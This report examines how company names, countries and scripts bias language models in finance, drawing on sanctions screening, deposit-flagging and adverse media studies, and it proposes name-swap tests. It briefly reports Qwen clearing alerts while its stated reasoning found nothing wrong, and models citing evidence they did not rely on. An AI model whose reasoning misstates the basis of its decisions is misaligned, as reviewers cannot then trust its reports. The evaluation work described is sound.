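Cao and colleagues traced the gap to missing news. Over two years, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in their Chinese database and fewer than two in their American one. GPT-4.1 was relatively optimistic about a company when its bad news had appeared mainly in China, and relatively pessimistic when its good news had appeared mainly there. Investors therefore can't predict the direction of a model's bias without knowing what news was in its training data.

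The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which both models received summaries of the Chinese news. GPT-4.1 lowered its price predictions by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap between them was no longer distinguishable from zero. Letting both models search the web closed about four-fifths of the price gap. For American companies, which both models presumably know well, there was no reliable gap to begin with.

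GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were also tested on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, and their predictions didn't reliably differ. This makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 simply reacts to Chinese names more favourably than DeepSeek does. Both models could still have penalised the names equally, because the test only compared one model with the other. Detecting such a penalty would require comparing the same model's predictions for these companies with its predictions for invented companies with English, Turkish or Spanish names.

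### Countries as cues about firms

A line in a supplier's file that reads "Country: Venezuela" may affect a model more than a Venezuelan company name would. Elbouanani and colleagues tested country names separately from company names, in sentences about governments. Sweden scored +0.62, Venezuela −0.53 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053, a gap nearly five times as large as the one between Western and Global South companies. The comparison is rough, because the country tasks concerned matters such as diplomatic credibility and humanitarian crises, not business.

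Chinese and Russian prompts produced the same broad ranking as English ones. Chinese and Russian names scored slightly lower when the prompt was in their own language than when it was in English.

A supplier's country can be real evidence of risk, so Calder needs to check whether the model's reaction to it goes beyond what the bank's risk policy allows. If the supplier's risk rating rises when a matched control country replaces Spain, the model is making a distinction that isn't in the policy.

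### Credit files and supplier scores

None of these experiments tested a model on a company's full loan file or a supplier assessment with only the name changed. Elbouanani and colleagues' sentences on financial risk and violations come closest, but each describes a single event. Applying the results to corporate lending and supplier checks therefore requires inference.

How much a name affects a decision probably depends a good deal on the form of the model's output. Suppose a buyer uses a model's label probabilities to give each of 400 suppliers a risk score from 0 to 100, then investigates the 20 with the highest scores. If a name adds half a point to a supplier's score, that can move it from 21st place to 20th, into the group that gets investigated, even though its label would have been "low risk" either way. Small shifts matter less to a bank that asks only for "approve" or "refuse",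 except on borderline files.

Combining several questions into one score can hide an effect. A financial company that gains 0.103 on quality and loses 0.139 on violations would look almost neutral if the two were averaged. A compliance team that sees only the violation rating would see the full loss, so each rating needs its own name-swap test.

The effect of company size is harder to extrapolate to Calder. Even the smallest companies in Lee and colleagues' test belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Calder is far smaller, and a model probably has no information about it or its Spanish suppliers, so it would have to rely on cues such as the tile trade, Spain or the Turkish trading name "Calder Seramik İthalat". A preference for familiar companies would matter more if Calder were competing for credit with a well-known importer.

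A direct test could give a model the same accounts and supplier records under four kinds of name: a well-known company, an obscure real company from the same industry and country, an invented company, and the placeholder "Company A". Recording the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict, as well as its final verdict, would reveal shifts too small to change the outcome.

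## Testing sanctions name screening

The name is evidence in sanctions screening, so swapping it should often change the verdict. A flip rate counts correct and incorrect changes together, so the tester needs cases with known answers. The system is biased if it makes more errors with names of one origin, script or spelling than with others.

In February 2023, Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39 for a customer on the UK's Russia sanctions list. BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the customer had opened the account with a UK passport that used a common alternative spelling of the name. The bank's software did not match the two spellings. Solicitor News' *£160,000 sanctions fine issued after screening failures at major UK bank* describes a second failure, in which a person wrongly concluded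 that the customer had been removed from both the UK and EU lists when only the EU listing had changed. OFSI, the UK Treasury office that enforces sanctions, fined the bank £160,000. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises other firms to consider whether their screening can handle variant spellings.

### How a search scores two names

Screening has two stages: a search raises an alert when a customer's name is similar enough to one on the list, and an analyst or a model then clears or escalates it. The search usually relies on *fuzzy matching*, which tolerates small differences in spelling. One common measure counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other:

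similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits / length of the longer name)

Suppose the list contains "Yousef Karakhan" and two customers have similar names.

| Customer | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yusuf Karahan | 3 | 80 |
| Yousef Karaman | 2 | 87 |

Karahan and Karakhan can be the same surname, because the Cyrillic letter х usually becomes "kh" in English and "h" in Turkish. Karaman is a different surname, but with a cut-off of 85, the search flags Mr Karaman and misses Mr Karahan, even if Mr Karahan is the listed man.

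Other measures, which ignore word order or give more weight to the start of a name, would score these pairs differently. But they all compare characters, so a legitimate alternative spelling scores like a run of typing errors, which puts some names at a disadvantage. As OpenSanctions points out, Arabic leaves many vowels unwritten, so people writing an Arabic name in Latin letters have to supply them and choose different ones. Changing "Abd al-Rahman" to "Abdurrahman" takes four edits and gives a similarity of 69, while a typo that drops one letter from "Simon Hartley" gives 92.

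### What each error costs

A missed match gives a sanctioned person access to the financial system, and the bank can be liable even if it acted in good faith. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and may delay the customer. Banks therefore set their cut-offs low and accept many false alarms.

The TransUnion case showed that false alarms can still do serious harm. The credit bureau passed "potential match" labels on to businesses before anyone had checked them, in effect running the first stage of screening without the second. The Los Angeles Times reported that a car dealership told Sergio Ramirez he was on a government "terrorist list". A jury awarded the 8,185 people in the class action more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

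The U.S. Supreme Court then limited who could claim. It held that 1,853 members of the class had suffered a concrete injury because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to businesses. Although "potential match" was not technically false, the court reasoned that the harm of being labelled a potential terrorist is close to that of being called one. The other members could not claim because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the court compared to a defamatory letter left in a drawer. A bank that shares an uncleared alert with a business partner could do the same kind of damage, whether or not the law in its country provides compensation.

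### Company names and addresses

A language model might reduce both errors, because it can recognise that two different strings are versions of one name. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve with 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists. They compared each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry and two close variants written by GPT-4o, one that counted as a match and one that did not. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the matching variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the non-matching one was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

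Eight models from four developers scored each pair from 0 to 100. Across cut-offs from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and also detected 11% more of the true matches.

Much of the models' advantage in detection disappeared once the text was cleaner. On the original text, the models detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method. After Allen and Hatfield standardised punctuation and abbreviations such as "ltd", the gain fell to about 17%, or 11% against the best fuzzy method. The models' reduction in false positives hardly changed, so it is the more robust result, but it depends on the labels. The test counts an alert matching "Mellot" to "Mellat" as false, yet a clerk could easily make that typo, and a cautious analyst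 might want to see the alert.

The test also covered the easier part of the problem. All the entries came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose main languages share an alphabet. Allen and Hatfield left out people's names because many of those on the lists are phonetic transliterations. They note that the most common languages on the American list are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. A bank can't assume that the 92% applies to names like Karakhan.

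The larger models were also slow, taking almost half a second per comparison, while the fuzzy methods handled 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that treats fuzzy scores below 45 as non-matches and scores above 98 as matches, and sends only the pairs in between to a model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy on their data, but it could fail badly on names in different scripts. "Юсуф Карахан" and "Yusuf Karahan" have no letters in common, so their fuzzy score would be close to zero and the cascade would reject the pair without sending it to a model.

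### Listed people with Turkish spellings

Huyut tested personal names and covered both stages. The watch list held 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists. Of the 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 represented listed people, with 200 for each of six versions of their names. Half of these 1,200 had a birth date that agreed with the list, and the rest had a minor discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not listed people. They included namesakes born at least five years apart from the listed person, people with the listed person's birth date but a different, similar-looking surname, and a general population.

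The table shows the percentage of listed people for whom the search raised an alert. The search in the second column also used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent names and let software compare them without matching letter by letter.

| Version of the listed name | Fuzzy matching | With embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact name | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Alias | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Changed word order or dropped part | 100.0 | 100.0 |
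| Typing errors | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0 | 74.0 |

Fuzzy matching missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, far more than any of the models later missed. These misses matter most because nobody reviews a match that the software doesn't flag. The search handled typing errors almost perfectly but missed nearly a third of the Arabic-origin names in ordinary Turkish spelling.

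Three open models, which a bank could run on its own computers, then judged the alerts under a written policy. They could clear an alert only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list or the name was clearly a different one. They could not clear it because of a minor date discrepancy or a variant spelling. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

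The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers to an investigator for every 1,000 screened. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sent 16.9, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 7.0 and Gemma 4 31B only 0.6. Most of the reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname. The rule could not clear them because it could not distinguish a different surname from another spelling of the same one.

### An error in the test data

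The models also wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people whose alerts they saw. Before the test, Huyut had set a safety standard that a model's miss rate could be at most 2 percentage points above the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The rule had missed 1.8%, so all three models passed.

The rule should not have missed anyone, because it cleared only customers with conflicting birth dates, and no listed person was supposed to have one. Huyut traced all its misses to a fault in the program that generated the customers. To create a minor discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day in the birth date. If the result was 0 or above 28, it used 18 instead, so a birthday on the 31st could become the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. This affected 21 listed people, and the search raised alerts for 20 of them. The rule cleared those 20,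 as the policy required, and the test recorded them as misses.

| Method | Misses in the original analysis (of 1,117) | Misses without the faulty cases (of 1,097) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Date rule | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 17 |

Without the faulty cases, the models' miss rates could be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's, so none of them met the standard. They had passed the first time partly because they escalated people whom the policy told them to clear. The pilot had contained two of the same faulty cases, but Huyut did not investigate the rule's misses then. A bank can use the method that eventually exposed the fault, which is to include a rule that should make no errors of a certain kind and investigate any it makes before trusting the results.

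The models missed listed people for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly treated minor date discrepancies as conflicts. Gemma mostly treated names with typing errors or a changed word order as belonging to someone else. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen rated the name and date as compatible but still cleared the alert, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Huyut suggests letting a rule check the date and a model judge only the name, but has not tested that combination. Huyut also recommends that people check a sample of cleared alerts, which is relevant to EU rules that will require human intervention in such decisions.

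Huyut breaks down the fuzzy matching results by type of name but does not do the same for the models' misses. The study is therefore good evidence that fuzzy matching fails more often on some types of name, but it does not show whether the models do too.

### Misses behind a high score

A single accuracy score can hide the more serious type of error. Smith and colleagues tested matching methods on pairs of records that OpenSanctions analysts had labelled as the same entity or different entities. They ranked the methods by F1, which weighs misses and false alarms equally. The rate of each error can be calculated from their published counts.

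| Method | F1 (%) | Matching pairs missed (%) | Different pairs wrongly matched (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based program | 91.33 | 0.6 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 98.95 | 0.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.53 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.45 | 8.0 | 3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher F1 score than the rule-based program but missed about 13 times as many matches, so it would have been the worst choice in the table for a bank whose priority is avoiding misses. GPT-4o missed nearly as few matches as the rule-based program and wrongly matched far fewer pairs. The rule-based program is also old. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) announced a replacement with fewer false positives and better matching across scripts.

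Smith and colleagues found that the models' errors clustered in matching names across different scripts and in handling small inconsistencies such as dates one day apart, which DeepSeek also had trouble with in Huyut's test. But only 3.8% of the pairs combined Latin with another script. A model could get every one of those wrong and still be right about 96% of all pairs, so the overall score is almost no guide to how well it screens customers whose names appear in Cyrillic on the list and in Latin letters at the bank.

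Models do better when they have more information than a name. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes whether two records match and a second looks for reasons to reject the proposal. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two records of Austrian deputy councillors had a similarity score of 0.97, but the councillors served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. The system correctly kept the records separate.

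OpenSanctions warns that this extra text can amplify bias when a model reads it, because a bank's internal notes are full of opinion. A note that Mr Karahan "seems evasive" has no bearing on whether he is the man on the list, but it could lead the model to escalate a doubtful match.

### Names in another script

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of script on name matching. They collected 601 pairs of names in which both names belonged to the same public figure, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and wrote them in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They also paired each figure with a different person, nearly always from the same occupation. Models had to classify each pair as one person or two.

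When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. When the question was in English, it recognised 56.3% and 28.2%. It correctly rejected more than 98% of the false pairs throughout. In a second test with 374 of the pairs, it recognised 48.8% in Latin letters and 5.3% in the Malayalam script.

Even the Latin results are poor because a birth name and a pseudonym may look nothing alike, so the model has to identify the person, which is harder than recognising a respelled surname. However, the gap between scripts remained for 154 pairs with very similar Latin spellings, with results of 32.1% in Latin letters and 10.8% in Devanagari.

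The much smaller Gemma 2 2B made the opposite error. When prompted in Marathi with names in Devanagari, it recognised 91.8% of the true pairs but also accepted about three-quarters of the false ones, so a test that counted only misses would have ranked it above Qwen.

Much of Qwen's failure came from its threshold for answering "yes". Its preference for "yes" was too weak on almost every Devanagari pair, but it was usually stronger for true pairs than for false ones. Gopal and colleagues chose a constant using separate pairs and added it to that preference. On 120 new people, this raised the share of true pairs that Qwen accepted from 5.8% to 80.8%, and the share of false pairs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The script did reduce Qwen's ability to tell true pairs from false ones somewhat, but by less than its answers suggested. A bank that applies one cut-off to every script could be missing true matches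 for the same reason.

Five programs that automatically convert names to Latin letters did not reliably improve performance, but using the Latin spelling people use for each figure restored Qwen's performance to its Latin-script level. The programs produced exactly that spelling for less than 5% of names. This favours storing known spellings of a customer's name over generating new ones, although the models in the study were small and older, and current commercial systems may perform better.

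### A test grid

None of these studies reports both errors for each combination of name origin, spelling and birth date. A bank can report them with a grid like this one, which uses the invented list entry "Yousef Karakhan". Each cell gives the correct answer under a policy like Huyut's.

| Customer's name | Date agrees | Minor discrepancy | No date recorded | Date conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
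| As listed: Yousef Karakhan | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Clear |
| Typing error: Yousef Karakahn | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Clear |
| Other Latin spelling: Yusuf Karahan | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Clear |
| Other script: Юсуф Карахан | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Clear |
| Different surname: Yousef Karaman | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The customers in the first four rows are listed people, except in the last column, where they are innocent namesakes. Everyone in the bottom row is innocent. The tester fills in the grid separately for each origin, such as Turkish, Arabic, Russian, Chinese and English, with many listed people in each. Every "escalate" cell then gets a miss rate and every "clear" cell a false alarm rate:

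- miss rate = listed people whom the system did not escalate / all listed people in the cell
- false alarm rate = innocent customers whom the system escalated / all innocent customers in the cell

Both rates should cover the whole system, so a listed person whom the search never flagged counts as a miss. Suppose a model escalates 98% of the listed people it sees, whatever their names. With Huyut's fuzzy search, the system would miss 2% of people under their exact names and 1 − 0.69 × 0.98, or about 32%, under Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. A test of the model alone would find no difference between the exact names and the Turkish spellings. The tester should still record results for the search and the model separately, to see which one needs fixing.

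Dividing false alarms by alerts can hide an unequal burden in the same way. Suppose the system wrongly escalates 5% of alerts for every group, but 10% of customers with Arabic names trigger an alert, compared with 1% of those with English names. The system then wrongly escalates 5 in every 1,000 customers with Arabic names and 0.5 in every 1,000 with English names. Differences like this are plausible because sanctions lists contain more names of some origins than others, and because some populations have fewer distinct surnames.

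Comparing spellings within one origin is a true name swap. The listed person and the birth date stay the same, so the right answer does too, and if the verdict changes, it is wrong for one of the spellings. Comparing origins is harder because the people are different. A gap between Turkish and English names could come from their length, how common they are or how many edits separate the variants. If the gap disappears among names with the same number of edits, the string comparison probably caused it rather than a reaction to the name's origin, though the errors still affect customers with those names.

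A test needs many listed people for each combination of name version and date. Huyut had 100 in each group. Even with no misses among 100 people, the true miss rate could be about 3%. Telling a 2% miss rate from a 4% one takes roughly 1,140 listed people in each group, so a bank may have to merge some groups and say in advance which ones.

Lower miss rates usually bring more false alarms. In Huyut's test, adding embeddings found 22 more listed people but raised 1,560 more alerts, about 71 for each additional person found. A real bank would face a much worse ratio, because hardly any of its customers are on a sanctions list. A model that clears alerts accurately is most useful here, because it lets the bank search more widely without overwhelming its investigators.

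## Testing fraud alerts and due diligence reports

Fraud alerts and due diligence reports are harder to grade than sanctions matches. A sanctions match is right or wrong, because the customer either is or isn't the listed person. For an alert or report, the model often produces a suspicion or a page of prose, and even the name beside a deposit can prompt a suspicion.

### Which deposits could be foreign?

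American mortgage lenders read applicants' bank statements to check where their money comes from. For *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) created synthetic statements from the summary statistics of 300 real ones and tested how well seven models answered loan officers' questions about them. In one experiment, they inserted a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" (ACH is the American network for bank transfers) followed by a name, which was the only clue to the deposit's origin. They then asked the models which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin".

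The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. The table shows the percentage flagged for each language, averaged over the seven models.

| Language of the name | Person, usual script | Person, Latin letters | Company, usual script | Company, Latin letters |
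|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 15.7 | – | 18.6 | – |
| Spanish | 50.0 | – | 71.4 | – |
| French | 42.9 | – | 62.9 | – |
| Arabic | 92.9 | 42.9 | 97.1 | 90.0 |
| Hindi | 92.9 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
| Chinese | 91.4 | 77.1 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

Transliterating the personal names into Latin letters cut the rate for the three scripts from 92.4% to 52.9%. The rate for Arabic and Hindi names fell to about the level of Spanish and French ones, but the rate for Chinese names stayed well above it. Among company names, only the Hindi ones had a large drop. A program had translated these invented company names, and Hindi business names often borrow English words, so the Hindi ones may have looked English again in Latin letters. The Latin-letter figures are the better guide to ordinary lending, because American bank statements rarely print names in Arabic or Chinese script and a model might reasonably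 treat the script itself as unusual.

The models behind these averages also behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the personal names in Latin letters, whatever their language, but 70% of those in other scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged nearly all the non-English names and 40% of the English ones. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Chinese companies, yet both flagged every Chinese name, even those in Latin letters.

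The wording of the question limits what this result shows. Any deposit identified only by its sender's name *could* be foreign, so a literal reader would list them all, and a reader who wanted positive evidence would list none. Neither reading justifies treating English and Arabic names differently. But a model might also take the question as a request for anything that hints at a foreign source, and a name can be a weak hint. The experiment shows that models use names as hints when asked for possibilities, but not that they would call the same deposits foreign if asked "Which deposits does the statement show to be foreign?" and allowed to answer "cannot determine". A bank could test both wordings on the same statements.

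The researchers also tested only ten personal names per language, made by arbitrarily pairing common first names with common surnames, so one name moves a model's rate by ten percentage points. GPT-5.5's zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. The gap between English names and names in Arabic script is far too large to be explained by the small sample, but the gap between Spanish names (50.0%) and transliterated Arabic names (42.9%) could easily depend on which ten names the researchers chose. They tested no Turkish names.

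### Hawala and other payment words

Toles and colleagues also tested the names of payment services, using a few questions that had nothing to do with foreign transfers. Replacing American services such as Venmo with foreign ones such as M-Pesa raised the rate at which models listed the payment by only 2.8 percentage points on average. They then used words for informal transfers, such as *hawala*, a system in which brokers pay out money on each other's behalf. The rate was 23.2 points higher than with the foreign services for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18 points higher for GPT-5.5, but 7.1 points lower for Claude.

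With so few questions, a single changed answer moves the rate for one word by about 14 points. Claude's fall is equivalent to half a changed answer, and Gemini's rise to less than two. The words also carry different associations. *Huìkuǎn* and *padala* are everyday Chinese and Filipino words for a remittance, while *hawala* has a long association with money-laundering cases. Gemini reacted more to *hawala* and the related *hundi* than to the other two. A bank may have good reason to ask about a hawala payment, since the word describes how the money moved. But many of the people who use such systems are low-paid migrants sending money home, so the bank should ask the same question it would ask about any cash-based transfer.

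### How a flag becomes a risk rating

Toles and colleagues measured flags, not loan decisions, and there seems to be no published study of what happens to a name-driven flag inside a bank. An invented example can illustrate the steps. Suppose Mr Karahan's brother Emre, who lives in Rochdale, lends Calder £8,000 by ordinary British bank transfer.

1. A model reading Calder's bank statements marks the deposit as possibly foreign because of the sender's name.
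2. An account manager asks for proof of the source of the funds. Emre takes three weeks to find the paperwork, and meanwhile the manager adds a note to the file: "possible foreign funds, source unconfirmed".
3. Months later, Calder's payments to a new Spanish account trigger an alert. The model drafting the alert narrative picks up the note and writes that the customer has previously received unexplained money from abroad.
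4. At the annual review, another model reads that narrative and raises Calder's risk rating from low to medium.

The name itself hardly matters by the last step, because the earlier note and narrative also affect the rating. If a tester swapped Karahan for Hartley only in the review file, the rating would probably stay the same. The tester has to start the swap in the bank statement and give each later model the text that earlier models wrote for the swapped version.

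Staff who treat every flag alike don't correct the imbalance. If 1,000 customers each received a deposit from someone with an English name, and another 1,000 each received one from someone with an Arabic name in Latin letters, models would flag 157 deposits in the first group and 429 in the second, at the average rates in the experiment. If staff then left one flag in ten unresolved in both groups, about 16 files in the first and 43 in the second would carry a note about unexplained foreign money.

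Some systems automate much of this chain. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts suspicious activity reports, which American banks file with the authorities. One component extracts risk indicators, and a planner uses them to choose which specialised agents to run, including one for country risk. A link to a high-risk country can prompt a search for negative news and watchlist entries, which go into the draft for an investigator to review. A mistaken country flag could trigger a search that another customer would not face, and each search could return results about someone else with the same name. The system masks sensitive details during the analysis and restores them in the draft. Masking may stop an agent from reacting to a surname, but it can't remove a mistaken flag already in the data.

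When British banks suspect someone of fraud, they sometimes tell a fraud prevention agency, which adds a marker to the person's file. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, a mistaken marker can leave someone with a closed account, a rejected mortgage application and no way to open another account.

Outsiders can rarely establish what led a bank to close an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes closures affecting an imam in France, whose bank gave no explanation, and Atilio Andrade, who ran a small remittance business in Spain. Andrade's second bank had wrongly labelled his money transfers as currency exchange, which an expert said banks treat as high-risk. His first bank denied using AI to close accounts, then acknowledged using algorithms with a person making the final decision. AlgorithmWatch couldn't reliably confirm whether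 an algorithm had caused either closure. These cases aren't evidence about language models or names, but they show why evidence from real customers is so scarce.

### The wrong person's record

The best-documented namesake errors come from public search tools. Browning (2026), writing in the *Elon Law Review*, describes the case of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer and US Air Force veteran. Microsoft's Bing produced a summary that listed his company, teaching post and degrees, followed by "However" and an eighteen-year prison sentence. A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban, had received that sentence. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", because each statement was true of one of the two men. The lecturer complained repeatedly, but the false link reappeared after Microsoft removed it.

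Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports the Canadian fiddler's claim that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, listed him as a registered sex offender with convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) links the mix-up to an offender from Newfoundland who shared only MacIsaac's surname.

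A model may mistake one person for another when their names differ only slightly in spelling. Wang and Song gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 names that were one letter away from a celebrity's, with no other context, and it took 66% of them for the celebrity's. It seldom relied on the mistaken identity when it had a text to read, so supplying details about the customer probably helps.

No court ruled on whether either man had been defamed. A judge sent Battle's claim to arbitration, and MacIsaac dropped his in July 2026. These cases involved tools for the general public. No comparable public case seems to involve a bank's own due diligence system, but banks seldom disclose how they reach decisions, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that such errors don't happen there.

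### An adverse media system and its identity question

The adverse media agent built by Chernakov and colleagues could mistake a namesake for the person being screened. To check identity, the agent has the model rate its confidence that a page "describes a person named [NAME]". If the agent is screening one Yusuf Karahan and finds a news report about another, convicted of fraud in a different city, a literal answer is 1 out of 1, because the report does describe a person with that name. The questions on negativity and risk also identify the subject only by name.

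Suppose three of the ten pages the agent finds concern the convicted man and score 0.9 for negativity, while the other seven score 0. The average is 0.27, but the model that writes the final verdict receives three pages with a perfect identity score and a serious crime. If the identity question instead specified Yusuf Karahan, director of Calder Tile Imports in Oldham, and included his date of birth, that model would have a reason to reject all three. This would be a small change, because the search component can already accept such details and users can edit the questions.

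Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent with three models on four groups of people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average risk scores were:

| Group | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Politicians and other holders of public office | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| People on financial regulators' watchlists | 0.167 | 0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730 | 0.863 |

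The order is sensible, but the test did little to check whether the system confuses people who share a name. The computer scientists were among the most published authors in their field, and a search for such a person mostly returns their own papers and university pages. The owner of a tile company in Oldham has few pages about him, which leaves room in the top ten results for other people with his name. The scientists' low scores are therefore a poor guide to the false alarms that ordinary customers would face. Sanctioned people were probably easy to score too, because a search for one is likely to return the sanctions notice itself.

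The researchers acknowledge that the system may confuse people who share a name or fail to recognize one person whose name is spelled two ways. It reads only English sources and gives old news the same weight as recent news. They didn't swap names, so the study can't show whether the agent judges the same conduct more harshly under some names than others.

A bank can test for both problems with saved search results. To test severity, it gives the model two versions of the same article, for example about a late tax return, naming the subject Karahan in one and Hartley in the other. To test identity, it adds an article about a namesake whose age, occupation and city all differ from the customer's, then removes those differences one at a time. The model's confidence that they are different people should fall as the differences are removed, and at the same rate for names of every origin.

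### Towns, trades and relatives

An AI system can also attribute one company's legal trouble to a similar company. In *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), the solar company Wolf River Electric complains that an AI Overview described it as facing a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales. According to Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, the overview cited four sources, and none mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River. Some concerned cases against other solar companies, and the overview apparently connected Wolf River to them because it was in the same trade and state.

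A language model can attribute a crime to the person who exposed it. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot linked a retired journalist to crimes from cases he had covered. Browning describes how ChatGPT called Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, a convicted briber when he was the whistleblower in the case. Both men's names did appear alongside the crimes, but the models got their roles wrong. An adverse media search would find the same articles, so a test set should include witnesses, victims and reporters as well as offenders.

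Fame doesn't seem to be the main cause of such mix-ups. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined questions about scientists in which a fact in the prompt should have settled the answer. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better known, the opposite of what a preference for famous names would produce. One GPT model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The study attributes the errors to learned links between people and particular institutions, awards or fields. This only indirectly supports taint by association in finance, but it suggests that a bank should also test lesser-known companies and people.

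Some connections deserve weight. A business partner's fraud conviction matters if the partner controls Calder's money, and anti-money-laundering rules require extra checks on the close relatives of senior politicians. A shared surname is not a connection of this kind. A tester can separate the two with an article about a fraud conviction in three versions:

- The offender is Emre Karahan, and the article identifies him as the director's brother.
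- The offender is Emre Demir, and the article identifies him as the director's half-brother.
- The offender is Emre Karahan from another city, and nothing links him to the director.

If the first two versions lead to the same verdict and the third has no effect, the model is responding to the relationship. If the third also lowers the verdict, the model is responding to the surname. Repeating the test with English names would show whether the model draws that inference more readily for Turkish families.

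There is very little evidence on town names. Bowen and colleagues tested city names and Elbouanani and colleagues tested country names, but neither test involved a model writing a report on a firm. It is still unclear whether replacing "Harrogate" with "Oldham" would make Calder's report more suspicious.

### Evidence for each claim

An obvious defence against invented suspicions is to require a source for every claim, as the anti-money-laundering system designed by Torres and colleagues does. The model must also list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence, so that a gap in the file isn't mistaken for a sign of guilt. A program then checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

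A model can still cite evidence it didn't rely on, so the researchers added counterfactual checks. They removed an important piece of evidence and ran the model again. If the explanation depended on that evidence, the model should stop citing it and change its reasoning or decision.

| System | Citations that exist | Sentences with matching evidence | Proper adjustment after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
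| Model without retrieved evidence | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| With retrieved evidence | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 98% | 88% | 76% |

Retrieved evidence almost eliminated invented citations, but the model still failed the removal test about 40% of the time. The full system passed 76% of the time, though that figure may be slightly inflated because the system screens its own answers with a similar check. The data were synthetic, the language models are unnamed, and the researchers didn't test the effect of names.

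The measure of matching evidence would also miss some name effects, because it only checks whether the cited item contains the people and figures mentioned in the sentence. The sentence "Mr Karahan's payments to the Spanish account may conceal Turkish interests" could pass by citing a bank statement that lists both Mr Karahan and the Spanish account, even though the statement doesn't support the suspicion. Wolf River's four irrelevant links are a real example of the same weakness.

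*SCAFDS* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for suspicious activity reports. Each claim about a transaction or relationship must correspond to an input that contributed strongly to a fraud model's score. This ties the report to the reason for the alert, but an influential input can still be unfair. If the fraud model relied heavily on a country label, as one of Multerer and colleagues' models did, a sentence about the country would satisfy the rule.

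Torres and colleagues also propose the opposite check, in which the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the order of equivalent transactions, and the decision should stay the same. Their main results include no figure for this check. A name swap is a check of this kind when applied to a merit question.

### A name swap for written reports

No published study seems to have run a name swap on complete due diligence reports and compared them claim by claim. A bank can do it by extending the procedure for verdicts:

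1. Save the documents and search results, and make a matched version for each name.
2. List the facts that a fair report should mention, favourable and unfavourable, before generating anything.
3. Generate several reports under each name, including repeat runs with no change.
4. Replace the names in the finished reports with placeholders, so that whoever compares them can't react to the names.
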